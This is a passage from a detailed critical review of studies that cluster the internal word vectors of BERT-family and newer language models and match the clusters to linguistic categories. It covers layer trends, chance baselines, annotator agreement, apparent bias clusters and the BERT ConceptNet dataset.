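| XLNet | 43.6% | 55.3% | 17% | 39% | 10% | 18% |
| BERT, cased | 47.2% | 61.5% | 13% | 42% | 7% | 15% |
| RoBERTa | 50.1% | 62.9% | 18% | 43% | 10% | 20% |
| BERT, uncased | 50.4% | 63.6% | 16% | 43% | 9% | 18% |
| ALBERT | 51.6% | 64.0% | 17% | 42% | 9% | 17% |
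| mBERT | 66.0% | 77.7% | 26% | 53% | 16% | 26% |
| XLM-R | 72.4% | 81.0% | 24% | 47% | 11% | 21% |

About half of the clusters in the English-only models matched a category. Many of the others combine several categories or contain words that share a meaning not covered by any of the schemes. The paper's caption calls the overall figures "coverage", but they measure alignment as defined above.

The models' ranking by alignment doesn't match their performance. XLNet has the lowest alignment but beats BERT on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. Sajjad and colleagues conclude the same and call for more controlled experiments on what causes the differences.

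The categories themselves differ widely in how often clusters matched them:

| Category | Share of clusters, across the seven models |
| --- | --- |
| N-grams | up to 48% |
| Suffixes | 1% (BERT, cased) to 25% (XLM-R) |
| Casing | 7–11% |
| Prefixes, first word, last word | under 1% each |
| Parts of speech | 13–26% |
| Semantic tags | 7–16% |
| Chunking | up to 7% |
| CCG supertags | up to 14% |
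| WordNet | 11–21% |
| LIWC | 5–16% |

Sajjad and colleagues conclude that the models encode word-form categories more than semantic ones and don't encode the same syntactic hierarchy as chunking and CCG. That may be right, but the schemes are hard to compare. A cluster of very mixed words can match "noun, singular", but it matches a CCG supertag only if nearly all its words play the same narrow grammatical role.

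Match rates also depend on the sample and the layer. In the last layer of cased BERT, Dalvi and colleagues found that 30 per cent of clusters matched a part of speech and 23 per cent matched a casing category, both roughly double the ConceptX averages or more. Part of the difference comes from comparing one layer with an average over all layers, and part probably comes from the sample, since the BERT study's clusters include so many classes of names.

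### What merging the tags adds

Sajjad and colleagues noticed that many unmatched clusters mixed closely related tags, such as past-tense verbs and gerunds. They merged the six verb tags into one, did the same for nouns, adjectives and other groups, and repeated the comparison with 27 part-of-speech classes and 15 semantic ones.

They write that the matches doubled for most models. That is about right for semantic tags but too low for parts of speech, where the share for cased BERT more than tripled, from 13 to 42 per cent. They overstate the gain in overall alignment, which they put at up to 17 points, for uncased BERT. In their tables, that model gained 13.2 points, and the largest gain was 14.3, for cased BERT. The overall gain is smaller than the gain for parts of speech because many of the clusters that newly matched "noun" or "verb" had already matched something else, such as a WordNet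 class.

In the BERT study, merging the tags into nine groups raised the part-of-speech match in the last layer from 30 to 50 per cent. Both teams take such results as a sign that the models learn a coarser hierarchy than the one linguists use. But merging tags can only add matches, because any cluster that is 90 per cent singular nouns is also at least 90 per cent nouns. A cluster of randomly chosen words is also more likely to match a broad class than a narrow one, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain reflects what the models learned without knowing how much random clusters would gain.

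### Why the multilingual models score highest

Sajjad and colleagues attribute much of the multilingual models' lead to how they split words. A vocabulary shared by many languages contains many short pieces, so these models split English words more often. On the news sample, mBERT produced 13 per cent more pieces than cased BERT. With more splitting, more words share a piece, and such words tend to form n-gram clusters.

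The 13 per cent and the large number of n-gram and suffix matches are measurements, but the link between them is a plausible inference that nobody tested. One test would be to cluster only words that every model keeps whole. As another explanation, Sajjad and colleagues speculate that a harder training task makes a model learn more of the nuances of language. They apply this to both the multilingual models and uncased BERT, which is trained without capital letters. They state without hedging that training on several languages causes a model to learn more linguistic properties, but that claim rests on the same comparison of seven models that differ in many other ways.

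Splitting might explain part of the multilingual models' lead on parts of speech. English endings often indicate the part of speech, so a model that groups words by their endings would also form some clusters that match grammatical categories. In the ConceptX paper, for example, one cluster matched both the suffix "-ed" and the class of words that open a verb phrase. The multilingual models did less well on the word lists, where spelling helps less. In its best layer, mBERT had 65 clusters that matched LIWC, compared with 186 for uncased BERT.

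In the overall score, a cluster of words containing "ace" counts the same as a cluster of adjectives. XLM-R's 72.4 per cent therefore partly reflects its vocabulary, and is weak evidence that XLM-R encodes more English grammar than BERT.

### How often clusters match by chance

Suppose a category makes up a share p of the sample, and a cluster is filled with random words. A cluster of two words matches if both belong to the category, which has probability p². A cluster of 20 words needs at least 18, which has probability

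Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 18, 19 and 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from 20. A cluster of six words, the smallest that Hawasly and colleagues accept, needs all six.

| Category's share of the sample | 2 words | 6 words | 20 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 9% | 0.07% | about 1 in 26 million |
| 50% | 25% | 1.6% | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 70% | 49% | 12% | 3.5% |

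Nouns of all kinds could well make up half of a news vocabulary. If so, about 250 of a thousand random two-word clusters would match "noun" by chance. Chance matches are very rare for 20-word clusters unless the category covers most of the sample.

The calculation assumes that the words are independent, but occurrences of the same word are not. A cluster with ten occurrences of "goal" and ten of "match" has 20 members but should be treated as a cluster of two. The calculation should therefore use the number of different words, which is why it is sensible to exclude clusters with five or fewer. The ConceptX paper mentions no such rule. Its clusters average at least 25 different words, so chance can't explain most of its matches, but the average doesn't show how many clusters are small enough to match a category by chance.

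### Controls with random clusters and untrained models

Random words are an easy baseline to beat, because words in a real cluster always have something in common, if only their spelling. An untrained network with the same architecture would be a harder baseline. It would still place words that share a subword close together, so it would probably produce a fair number of n-gram clusters. It should produce far fewer clusters that match "adjective" or "geopolitical origin".

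Neither Sajjad and colleagues nor Hawasly and colleagues report a control with random clusters or an untrained model. There seems to be no published control of either kind for this measure.

Two studies ran untrained controls for related methods, with different results. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models, a family of text generators, and on copies of those models with randomised weights. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn to rewrite a model's vectors as combinations of a few features from a large set. The study then scored how well automatically written descriptions fitted 100 random features from each autoencoder. Trained and randomised models scored similarly, and both scored far above a control that was near chance.

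*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for interpretable features directly in the dimensions of three models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the search scored between 0.76 and 0.84 in the trained models and between 0.60 and 0.68 in untrained copies. An unsupervised search of the untrained copies found one candidate feature in 600 attempts, and its words ("widely", "itched", "installed") had nothing in common. The study attributes the untrained copies' above-chance scores to similarities between input vectors that survive the random layers, much like the effect of shared pieces on n-gram clusters.

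Whether an untrained model passes seems to depend on how demanding the test is. For ConceptX, the part-of-speech and semantic matches would probably hold up better in a comparison with an untrained model than the n-gram and suffix matches, but this is a guess, since nobody has run that comparison.

### BERT-based taggers

The taggers are a further weakness, because the labels for BERT's clusters come from BERT. If BERT's vectors don't separate two categories well, a BERT-based tagger is likely to confuse them too, and its wrong tags will match the clusters. The taggers are around 96 per cent accurate, so this can't affect a large share of the labels. It also doesn't seem to favour the original BERT models, whose part-of-speech match is the lowest of the seven. However, the example command in the published code, *Analyzing Latent Concept in Pre-trained Transformer Models*, uses a multilingual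 BERT to tag parts of speech. If the ConceptX results came from the same tagger, mBERT would have benefited most, and it does have the highest part-of-speech match, though that may be a coincidence.

The problem is more serious in a check by Durrani and colleagues that otherwise supports the measure. They fine-tuned BERT on part-of-speech tagging and found that the share of matching clusters rose from at most 23 per cent to about 84 per cent, as it should if the measure works. But their labels also came from a BERT model trained on part-of-speech tagging, so the check partly compares two near-copies of the same model. Hawasly and colleagues used hand-made tags with the same clustering method, number of clusters and threshold, and found a match of 47.8 per cent in the last layer of a BERT model fine-tuned in the same way. The two studies may have clustered different text, so the numbers aren't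 strictly comparable, but circular labels would make the figure from Durrani and colleagues higher.

Hand-made tags avoid the problem but limit the analysis to text that somebody has already tagged. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) uses them to study how sparse autoencoders represent parts of speech.

### Overlap and use

Like a successful probe, a match between a cluster and a category doesn't show that the model uses the category. It also doesn't show that the category explains why the words cluster together. In ConceptX, more than 98 per cent of the clusters that matched a casing category consisted of named entities. The model very likely grouped these words as names of people, places or organisations, but a program that compares clusters with a list of categories would still label them "title case" because English capitalises names.

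## Which concepts appear at which layers

The clusters change with depth, which an average over all of a model's layers hides. Dalvi and colleagues counted how many of the 1,000 clusters matched each category at the embedding layer of cased BERT and at each of the 12 layers above it. Clusters in the lowest layers tend to group words that share letters or dictionary meanings, while those in the upper layers tend to group names or words that share a grammatical role.

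| Category | Trend from the embedding layer to layer 12 | Matching clusters in layer 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N-grams | Highest in the embedding layer, then falls steadily | 20 |
| Suffixes | Peaks in the lower-middle layers | 5 |
| WordNet | High at first, falls after the middle layers | 39 |
| LIWC | High at first, falls after the middle layers | 15 |
| Parts of speech | Low at first, high in the middle and upper layers | 297 |
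| Semantic tags | Low at first, high in the middle and upper layers | 96 |
| CCG supertags | Low at first, high in the middle and upper layers | 87 |
| Chunking | Low at first, high in the middle and upper layers | 63 |
| Casing | Rises throughout | 229 |
| First word of the sentence | Mostly in the last layers | 35 |

A cluster can match several categories, so the counts overlap.

### How to read the published curves

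Both 2022 papers plot these trends as curves, dividing a category's matches in each layer by its highest number of matches in any layer of that model. Every curve therefore peaks at 1, whether that represents hundreds of clusters or ten. In mBERT, for example, parts of speech match 389 clusters (38.9 per cent) in their best layer, while LIWC matches 65 in its best layer. The curves show in which layer a category has the most matches, but not which of two categories has more matches in a given layer.

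This matters most for rare categories. In ConceptX, suffixes matched about 1 per cent of cased BERT's clusters on average, or around ten per layer. The rise and fall of BERT's suffix curve may therefore involve only ten or twenty clusters.

### Shared letters in the lowest layers

Words that share a subword piece share part of their averaged vector, and so tend to form n-gram clusters. A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that the vectors of all the pieces have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, and ignore the position component. The squared distance between two words is then:

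| Two different words | Squared distance |
| --- | --- |
| Neither is split | 2 |
| Each has two pieces, none in common | 1 |
| Each has two pieces, one in common | 0.5 |

Ward's method therefore joins two words that share a piece long before it joins two whole words. Averaging also halves the distance between split words that share no pieces, so rare words should tend to end up together whatever they mean. Real piece vectors are related, so the true distances will differ, but the effect should be in the same direction.

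In higher layers, each piece's vector reflects more of its sentence, so the same piece no longer has the same vector in different words, and the n-gram clusters break up. Dalvi and colleagues think suffix clusters last through more layers in BERT because suffixes often carry grammatical information. For instance, the suffix "ful" turns a noun into an adjective, while the string "ome" has no such function.

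That is plausible, but in the same paper the suffix matches of RoBERTa and XLNet fall steadily from the bottom layers up, even though English suffixes carry the same grammar for those models. Sajjad and colleagues also describe suffixes as declining along with n-grams. Cased BERT has few suffix clusters, so its peak in the lower-middle layers may be partly noise.

### Word meaning before any context

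The WordNet and LIWC matches in the lower layers include clusters of words related in meaning. Dalvi and colleagues inspected some of these clusters and found one of family relations and another of spatial directions. But these categories lead in the lower layers partly because of how the tags work.

Apart from the position component, a word's vector in the embedding layer is the same in every sentence. Its WordNet and LIWC tags are also fixed, but its part-of-speech tag can change. For example, a cluster might contain 10 occurrences each of 25 words, where 17 of the words are always nouns and the other 8, such as "play", are nouns half the time and verbs the other half. The noun and verb uses have the same vector apart from position, so all 250 occurrences stay together. Of these, 170 + 40 = 210 are nouns, or 84 per cent, which is below the 90 per cent threshold. If WordNet lists all 25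 words in one class, the same cluster matches that class at 100 per cent.

In a higher layer, the 40 verb uses can move to another cluster, leaving 210 occurrences that are all nouns. Context can therefore create part-of-speech matches, but sorting occurrences this way can't improve a WordNet match. Sajjad and colleagues give the same reason in general terms, noting that WordNet and LIWC ignore context, as does the embedding layer.

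This explains why WordNet starts ahead of parts of speech, but not why words with similar meanings share a cluster. If every word had a fixed random vector, a cluster would contain 25 unrelated words and would rarely match a WordNet class. Training must have given words with similar meanings similar embedding vectors.

In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) used k-means to sort the embedding vectors of RoBERTa's 50,265 tokens into 200 clusters, without running any sentences through the model. They discounted 74 clusters that consisted of symbols, word pieces or variants of a single word. Of the other 126, they judged 67 to be clearly grouped by meaning, such as clothing, time zones and North American sports teams.

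Judging clusters by eye can be lenient, so Grindrod and Grindrod also compared the clusters with word ratings that psychologists had collected from people. In one cluster of 340 words, which included "horrible" and "disgusting", 79 per cent of the words had a pleasantness rating below 4 on a scale from 1 to about 9, compared with 18 per cent of all the rated words. Grindrod and Grindrod drew 100,000 random groups of the same size, and none had a distribution nearly as improbable. ConceptX lacks this kind of control for chance. In total, 73 of the 200 clusters had a very improbable distribution on at least one of five properties, most often how concrete the words were.

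Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, measured how well clusters from different layers match human categories. They clustered the vectors that more than 40 models give to 1,049 items, such as "robin" and "chair", which psychologists in the 1970s had sorted into 34 categories. They scored the clusters by adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement with the human categories and 1 for a perfect match. The embedding layers averaged about 0.45, and the best layer of each model averaged about 0.55. Some of that gain may come from picking the best of many layers. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a single vector, scored about as well as the best layers of current models.

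Most of the match with WordNet in the early layers probably needs no context, because it reflects what the model has stored about each word before the first layer processes the sentence.

The later decline is harder to explain. Moving the verb uses of "play" to another cluster doesn't spoil a WordNet match, since the words that remain still belong to the same class. The matches can fall only if words from different classes cluster together, presumably because they have the same role in their sentences. Shani and colleagues' scores also suggest that category information survives in at least some contextual layers, although they tested listed items in fixed prompts rather than words in news text. Repeating the 2022 comparison on text in which people had marked each word's sense in its sentence would test whether the context-free tags cause the decline.

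### Grammar and names in the upper layers

Sajjad and colleagues found that clusters match parts of speech, semantic tags, chunking and CCG best around layers 8 to 10 of 12. They argue that these tags depend on the sentence, so a model has to combine a word with its neighbours before it can group words by tag. Matches for chunking and CCG decline towards the last layer.

Syntactic matches seem to peak earlier in code models. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* reports the best ones in the early and middle layers.

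Casing is a property of spelling, but casing clusters are distributed across layers like part-of-speech clusters rather than n-gram clusters. This is because nearly all casing clusters consist of named entities. In the embedding layer, a rare surname is represented by the average of its word pieces, so it lies near other words that contain those pieces. The rest of the sentence shows that the word names a person, and perhaps that the person plays football, and by the last layer BERT has grouped it with similar names. The 229 casing clusters in layer 12 are therefore mainly clusters of names.

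The share of clusters that match known categories differs a good deal between models. Sajjad and colleagues report that in mBERT's best layers, 38.9 per cent of clusters match parts of speech and 30 per cent match semantic tags. They put these figures 18 and 15 per cent above those for uncased BERT, which would be about 21 and 15 per cent if they mean percentage points. Dalvi and colleagues found that RoBERTa and XLNet match grammatical categories substantially more often than cased BERT, but match WordNet and LIWC categories less often.

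### The last layers

First-word clusters appear mainly in BERT's last layers. Dalvi and colleagues call this somewhat unexpected, because the embedding layer explicitly encodes position yet has no such clusters. A likely reason is that occurrences of the same word in that layer have the same token vector and differ only in position, so Ward's method groups them by word first. The 35 first-word clusters in layer 12 are consistent with the ConceptX finding that fewer than 1 per cent of clusters match this category. If the other layers had none, the average over 12 layers would be 0.3 per cent.

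Neither paper explains why the information appears at the end. One guess is that the training task causes this. BERT's last layer has to supply what is needed to recover a missing token exactly, including its capital letter, and an ordinary word such as "clashes" usually has a capital only at the start of a sentence. One hand-labelled cluster fits this guess. It contains "Attackers", "Backlash", "Clashes" and "Cops", and its label combines the first position, the capital letter and the theme of demonstrations.

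In the last layers, matches fall for most categories in several models, and no single category dominates. Both papers use the training task to explain this broader pattern. Dalvi and colleagues infer that these layers form new groups that serve the training task and that no existing scheme describes. They infer this from the drop in matches, since nobody has identified the new groups.

XLNet and mBERT lose many of their part-of-speech and chunking clusters in the final layers, while BERT keeps most of them. XLNet's training task may explain its loss, because the model learns to predict words in shuffled orders instead of filling in blanks. But mBERT has the same design and training task as BERT, and differs mainly in its vocabulary and the languages of its training text, so the task alone doesn't explain why mBERT loses these clusters. An earlier study of individual neurons, by some of the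 same researchers, also found that BERT retains linguistic information deeper in the network, while XLNet holds most of it in earlier layers.

ALBERT is the main exception to all these trends. Its curves vary much less across layers, and its last layers still contain clusters of every category. ALBERT uses the same weights at all 12 layers, whereas the other models can specialise each layer. Sajjad and colleagues attribute the flatter curves to this weight sharing, which seems right, though they studied only one model that shares weights.

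### How this compares with probing

Sajjad and colleagues compare the layers where their clusters peak with results from probes that Liu and colleagues trained in 2019. Those probes were most accurate at chunking and CCG on layers 7 and 8, close to where the matching clusters peak.

The agreement between clustering and probing is encouraging because a probe can find a property that is too weak to form its own cluster. In the embedding layer, for example, a probe could tag most words correctly by learning each word's usual part of speech, but few clusters there match a part of speech. Clustering should therefore tend to place a property in a later layer than probing does, where the property becomes prominent.

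The results from clustering and probing agree less on the order of syntax and meaning. Tenney and colleagues (2019) probed BERT and found syntactic information concentrated in earlier layers, while semantic tasks benefited from later ones. In the clusters, syntactic and semantic tags increase together across layers, and dictionary meaning (WordNet classes) appears before both. Much of the conflict probably comes from different uses of the word "semantic". The semantic probing tasks include working out who did what to whom, which depends on relations between words in a sentence. A WordNet class describes a single word, so a model can store it in the embedding layer.

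### Text-generating models

*Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent of the 2022 studies for newer models. It clusters token vectors from every layer of GPT-2, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. For each layer, it takes the same 100,000 tokens, compresses each vector to 50 numbers with a method that tries to keep neighbours together, and looks for dense regions of at least 50 tokens. The analyst doesn't set the number of clusters, K, and tokens outside any dense region stay unassigned.

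The share of tokens assigned to any cluster fell from about 65 per cent in the early layers to about 40 per cent in the later ones, and the early clusters were also better separated. Ward's method puts every vector in one of K clusters, so the 2022 curves couldn't show such a change. The compression step may account for some of the change, because it distorts distances about three times as much in the early layers as in the later ones.

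Specht and colleagues had a language model label each cluster as syntactic, semantic, mixed or unclear. Across all layers, 45 per cent of Llama's clusters were syntactic and 46 per cent semantic, compared with 53 and 40 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The syntactic share stayed high through roughly the first half of Llama's layers and the first two thirds of Qwen's, then shrank as mixed clusters became more common.

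This only partly resembles BERT. The increase in mixed clusters fits the idea that later layers combine several properties of a word, but the 2022 studies found few grammatical clusters in the lowest layers. The difference may come from how the clusters were labeled. In a related experiment on English and Mandarin, Specht and colleagues counted both grammar and surface form as syntactic. If the same rule applied here, clusters of words with shared letters, which would be labeled n-grams in ConceptX, would count as syntactic and raise the syntactic share in early layers.

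For each cluster, the labelling model judged whether the tokens themselves or the tokens that came next explained it better. In both models, over 93 per cent of clusters depended only on the tokens themselves, and none depended only on the next tokens. Clusters that depended on both made up 6.6 per cent in Llama and 3.7 per cent in Qwen, and became more common towards the last layers. Training to predict the next token therefore seems to influence the last layers, but most clusters there still describe the current word.

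Specht and colleagues also measured how similar the groupings of two layers are. Let Pᵢ be the list of token i's degrees of membership in the clusters of one layer. Two tokens are similar in that layer to the degree

s(i, j) = 1 − ½ Σ |Pᵢ − Pⱼ|, summed over all clusters

The score for two layers is 1 minus the average difference between their values of s over all pairs of tokens. For nearly every layer in nine models, the other layer with the highest score was a direct neighbour, so the groupings change gradually. In the larger models, the early layers resemble only their neighbours, a block of middle layers shares similar groupings, and a last block forms near the output, with most of the change happening between the blocks.

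Unrelated groupings don't score 0, so the absolute scores need careful interpretation. If membership were all or nothing and each layer left 60 per cent of tokens unassigned, two unrelated groupings would score about 0.64. Specht and colleagues plot their scores on a scale from 0.60 to 0.85.

Two other results show that the depth of a concept isn't fixed. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* found that the overall share of sparse autoencoder features representing parts of speech rose by only 19 per cent between layers 2 and 30, although the particular features changed. That is much flatter than BERT's part-of-speech curve, perhaps because sparse features, like probes, can detect a property that doesn't dominate the distances between representations. Shani and colleagues examined OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, at 57 stages of its training and found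 that semantic processing moved from the deep layers to the middle ones as training progressed.

All of this evidence comes from small or older models. Specht and colleagues stop at 32 billion parameters and include no mixture-of-experts models, a common design in which only part of the network processes each token. Their clustering step also limits them to about 100,000 tokens per layer. Shani and colleagues study models with up to 72 billion parameters, but only on their list of 1,049 items. They left out GPT-5 and Claude because the method requires the models' internal vectors, which the companies don't release. No published study seems to have clustered the layers of a frontier model.

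## Concepts that match no existing category, and their annotation by hand

Between 27.6 per cent (XLM-R) and 56.4 per cent (XLNet) of ConceptX's clusters matched no existing category. Dalvi and colleagues examined unmatched clusters in BERT and found three kinds. Some mix known categories, such as singular and plural nouns. Others have an obvious common property that none of the schemes covers, such as a group of compound words. In the rest, nobody could find anything the words share.

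The published figures for cased BERT give a rough estimate of how common each kind of unmatched cluster is. About 53 per cent of the model's clusters matched no existing category. Merging related tags produced matches for a further 14 per cent of all clusters, so at least that many were mixtures of related tags. People who read a sample of final-layer clusters could make no sense of 13 per cent. Subtracting both groups from the 53 per cent leaves about a quarter of all clusters, which people can interpret but the existing schemes miss. The estimate is crude because the first two figures are averages over 12 layers, while the third comes from one layer of a different sample.

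### Mixtures of known categories

Sajjad and colleagues give three examples of mixtures. One cluster combines place names with the adjectives derived from them, another contains verbs for mental processes, and a third contains past, present and gerund forms of verbs with similar meanings. The third cluster can't match "past-tense verb" because too many of its verbs are in other forms, and no scheme in the comparison has a category for the meaning they share. Such a cluster is multi-faceted, meaning that its words share several properties.

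To measure how mixed the clusters are, Sajjad and colleagues counted how many part-of-speech tags are needed to cover 90 per cent of each cluster's words. In the table, columns 1 to 6 give the share of clusters that need that many tags. The last two columns give the sum of these shares and, for comparison, the share of clusters that matched any category in the main study.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum | Matched any category |
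| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, cased | 13% | 11% | 14% | 6% | 2% | 1% | 47% | 47.2% |
| BERT, uncased | 16% | 12% | 13% | 6% | 1% | 0% | 48% | 50.4% |
| mBERT | 26% | 20% | 14% | 4% | 1% | 0% | 65% | 66.0% |
| XLM-R | 24% | 23% | 18% | 4% | 1% | 0% | 70% | 72.4% |
| RoBERTa | 18% | 13% | 11% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 50% | 50.1% |
| ALBERT | 17% | 13% | 15% | 5% | 1% | 1% | 52% | 51.6% |
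| XLNet | 17% | 12% | 9% | 3% | 1% | 0% | 42% | 43.6% |

The paper's conclusion that a combination of three categories explains a majority of the clusters holds only for the two multilingual models, where one to three tags cover 60 and 65 per cent of clusters. For the other five models, they cover between 38 and 45 per cent.

The table leaves out 30 to 58 per cent of each model's clusters. If it were meant to cover every cluster, the missing ones would all need seven or more tags, which is hard to believe when hardly any need five or six. The percentages for each model also add up to within 2.5 points of the share of clusters that matched any category in the main study. The table may therefore include only clusters that had already matched something, in which case it provides no evidence about the unmatched ones. Sajjad and colleagues don't describe it that way, and the similarity could be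 a coincidence. The gain from merging related tags is safer evidence that mixtures are common.

### How people labelled BERT's clusters

Dalvi and colleagues drew 279 clusters at random from the 1,000 in the last layer of cased BERT and had three annotators read them. Labelling by hand is expensive, so they left out the other layers. (For a later dataset, QCRI's *Transformers Concept Net*, the Qatar Computing Research Institute had ChatGPT help with the labels instead.)

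The annotators saw each cluster as a word cloud, in which more frequent words are larger, together with the sentences the words came from. They answered two questions with "yes", "no" or "can't judge":

1. Is the cluster meaningful?
2. Can the cluster and its sibling in the tree form a meaningful group together?

After a "yes", the annotator named the group with either an existing label or a new one. The list of labels started empty and grew with each round. Labels go from general to specific, as in "semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey", and a cluster can have several. For example, a cluster of German footballers' first names that all open a sentence would get four labels, for German origin, football, first names and sentence position.

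The annotation platform, described by Alam and colleagues, lets annotators look words up on Google and suggests labels from existing schemes so that they needn't rediscover nouns and verbs. These suggestions may have influenced the annotators, since two labels in the final dataset, "LIWC:funct" and "WORDNET:noun.person", seem to come straight from existing schemes. Alam and colleagues mention six linguists, while Dalvi and colleagues mention three annotators. Possibly six people shared the work and three of them read each cluster.

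| Question | Yes | No |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the cluster meaningful? | 243 of 279 (87.1%) | 36 |
| Does it form a meaningful group with its sibling? | 142 of 187 (75.9%) | 45 |

The second question covers fewer clusters because the other 92 had no sibling. Allowing for sampling error in the first result, between about 84 and 90 per cent of all 1,000 clusters are meaningful if the judgements are right.

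How far to trust the judgements depends on how well the annotators agreed. Dalvi and colleagues report Fleiss's κ, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. They found 0.61 for the first question and 0.64 for the second, which by a common convention counts as "substantial". But their appendix shows that they compared each annotator's answers with the consolidated answers, not with those of the other annotators. Each annotator's answers helped to decide the consolidated ones, so this comparison inflates the measured agreement.

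On the first question, annotators agreed with the final answer 91.7 per cent of the time. If the final answer was simply the majority's, each annotator was the lone dissenter on 8.3 per cent of clusters, and any two annotators disagreed on 16.6 per cent, so P is 0.834. Two people who each said "yes" to a random 87 per cent of clusters would agree on 77.5 per cent of all clusters, so κ = (0.834 − 0.775) / 0.225, or about 0.26, which counts as "fair" by the same convention. Dalvi and colleagues don't explain how they settled disagreements, so 0.26 is only an illustration, but κ between the annotators was probably well below 0.61.

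The study also had no control for either question. People are good at finding a theme in any list of words, but the study didn't include groups of random words to see how many the annotators would accept. For the second question, random pairs of clusters might also have scored well, because two clusters of names can always merge into "names" and BERT's last layer has many such clusters.

### What the labels describe

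The annotators produced 174 different labels, of which 152 are semantic, 11 lexical, 10 morphological and one syntactic. These counts don't show that BERT's last layer is almost entirely about meaning, because the annotators had instructions to look for meaning first, then syntax, then anything else. Fine distinctions of meaning also need many labels, whereas a single label covers all of the roughly ten clusters of sentence-opening words.

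Two of the clusters separate percentages from sums of money. The annotators labelled the second a money figure, and also noted that its numbers follow a currency symbol or come before a word ending in "-illion". This detail suggests that the clusters could reflect which words stand next to a number, without any general notion of money, since BERT's vector for "2.4" draws on neighbouring words such as "percent" or "million".

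The words in a cluster can share several properties, as clusters of hyphenated adjectives show. One consists of ages such as "10-year-old", and its labels cover the hyphen, the ending, the part of speech and the topic of age. Another contains periods of time, such as "ten-year" in "ten-year Treasury bond". A tagger would correctly tag the words in both clusters as adjectives but miss most of what they have in common. The cluster labels can't show which of these properties caused the words to be clustered together.

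The most cited example, BERT's grouping of animals, is also the least secure. Dalvi and colleagues write that BERT separates animals into land, sea and flying groups. Their list of labels has land animals and sea animals but no flying ones, and QCRI's *BERT Concept Net*, the web page for the released data, shows a cluster of birds labelled as land animals. So BERT may well have grouped the birds, but the annotators did not label them as flying animals. The sea animals include salmon, trout, crabs, herring, oysters and squid, all of which people eat. "Seafood" would fit these words about as well as "sea animal", and may be the more natural reading in news text. Specht and colleagues call the labels that a language model wrote for their clusters "hypotheses for inspection", a description that also fits labels written by people.

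### Clusters that suggest bias

Dalvi and colleagues found a cluster that groups words for female relatives, such as "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt", with the domestic jobs "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". They argue that BERT must have linked these jobs to women because of its training data, since the sentences don't indicate anyone's gender. One of their examples is a headline about the "good housekeeping" of welfare staff, which has nothing to do with women.

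Another cluster groups names by origin and contains "Musa" from the sentence "Bookings: Dzagoev, Schennikov, Musa, Akinfeev", a list of footballers who received yellow cards. Dalvi and colleagues point out that nothing in the sentence indicates where Musa comes from, yet BERT places the name with names from the Arab region. The player is almost certainly Ahmed Musa, a Nigerian who played for CSKA Moscow with the other three. If so, BERT has grouped the name with similar names, but the player is not from the Arab region.

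These clusters show that certain vectors lie close together in BERT's last layer. For the names, this is good evidence that the vectors contain information about origin that the sentence doesn't supply. The evidence for a gender stereotype is weaker. A maid is by definition a woman, and all these words relate to home and family, which might explain why they cluster without any link to gender. It would help to know which clusters contain "butler", "grandfather" and "nurse", but Dalvi and colleagues don't report this.

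Dalvi and colleagues accept that it is natural for a model to form clusters like these, but see a danger in using them for general predictions. A loan decision, for example, shouldn't depend on the background of the applicant's name. They didn't test whether BERT uses such clusters in its predictions. One could fine-tune BERT on loan decisions, swap the applicants' names and count how many decisions change. One could also remove the information about origin from the vectors and see whether the decisions stay the same.

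The paper's abstract describes the finding as "potential biases learned in the model", while *Discovering Latent Concepts in BERT*, a one-page summary by Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, attributes the potential biases to the training data. Neither claims that BERT discriminates, and the clusters would not support that claim.

### From 279 clusters to a million instances

The annotated clusters contain only words from the original sample. To get more examples of each concept, Dalvi and colleagues built BERT ConceptNet (BCN) by assigning words from new sentences to the annotated clusters.

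They first tried the simplest rule, which assigns a new vector to the cluster with the nearest mean. This was inaccurate, which they put down to the irregular shape of the clusters. They then trained a logistic regression classifier on the labelled clusters. In its usual form, it learns a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ for each cluster k, and gives a new vector x the probability

pₖ = exp(wₖ·x + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

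of belonging to cluster k. The classifier had a precision of 75 per cent on held-out data. Dalvi and colleagues write that they held out a tenth of the clusters, but they must mean a tenth of the words, since a classifier can't recognise a cluster it has never seen.

To raise precision, they kept an assignment only when the highest probability was at least 0.97. This discards many correct assignments, but news text is plentiful, so they could process more of it to compensate. They ran the classifier on 2 million new sentences and obtained 997,195 labelled instances, an average of 5,731 for each of the 174 labels. If the new sentences averaged 20 words, as in the original sample, the classifier labelled about one word in 40.

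They don't report the precision above the threshold, so the share of wrong labels in BCN is unknown. It is presumably well below 25 per cent, but the classifier seems to have learned only the labelled clusters, and BERT's last layer has 721 others. The classifier has no correct label for a word that belongs in one of those, and classifiers can be very confident about inputs unlike any they were trained on.

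The results can still be impressive. One sentence in the released data mentions the Emirates Stadium, home of the football club Arsenal. The dataset labels "Emirates" there as British sport, although the word alone would suggest a country or an airline.

| BCN cluster | Instances | Different words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adverbs in "-ly" (the largest) | 75,166 | 1,089 |
| Months of the year | 16,041 | 37 |
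| Ages in "-year-old" | 7,847 | 251 |
| Feminine roles | 5,627 | 278 |
| Percentages | 5,001 | 829 |
| Sums of money | 4,568 | 798 |
| Muslim names | 2,748 | 106 |
| Sea animals | 1,920 | 57 |

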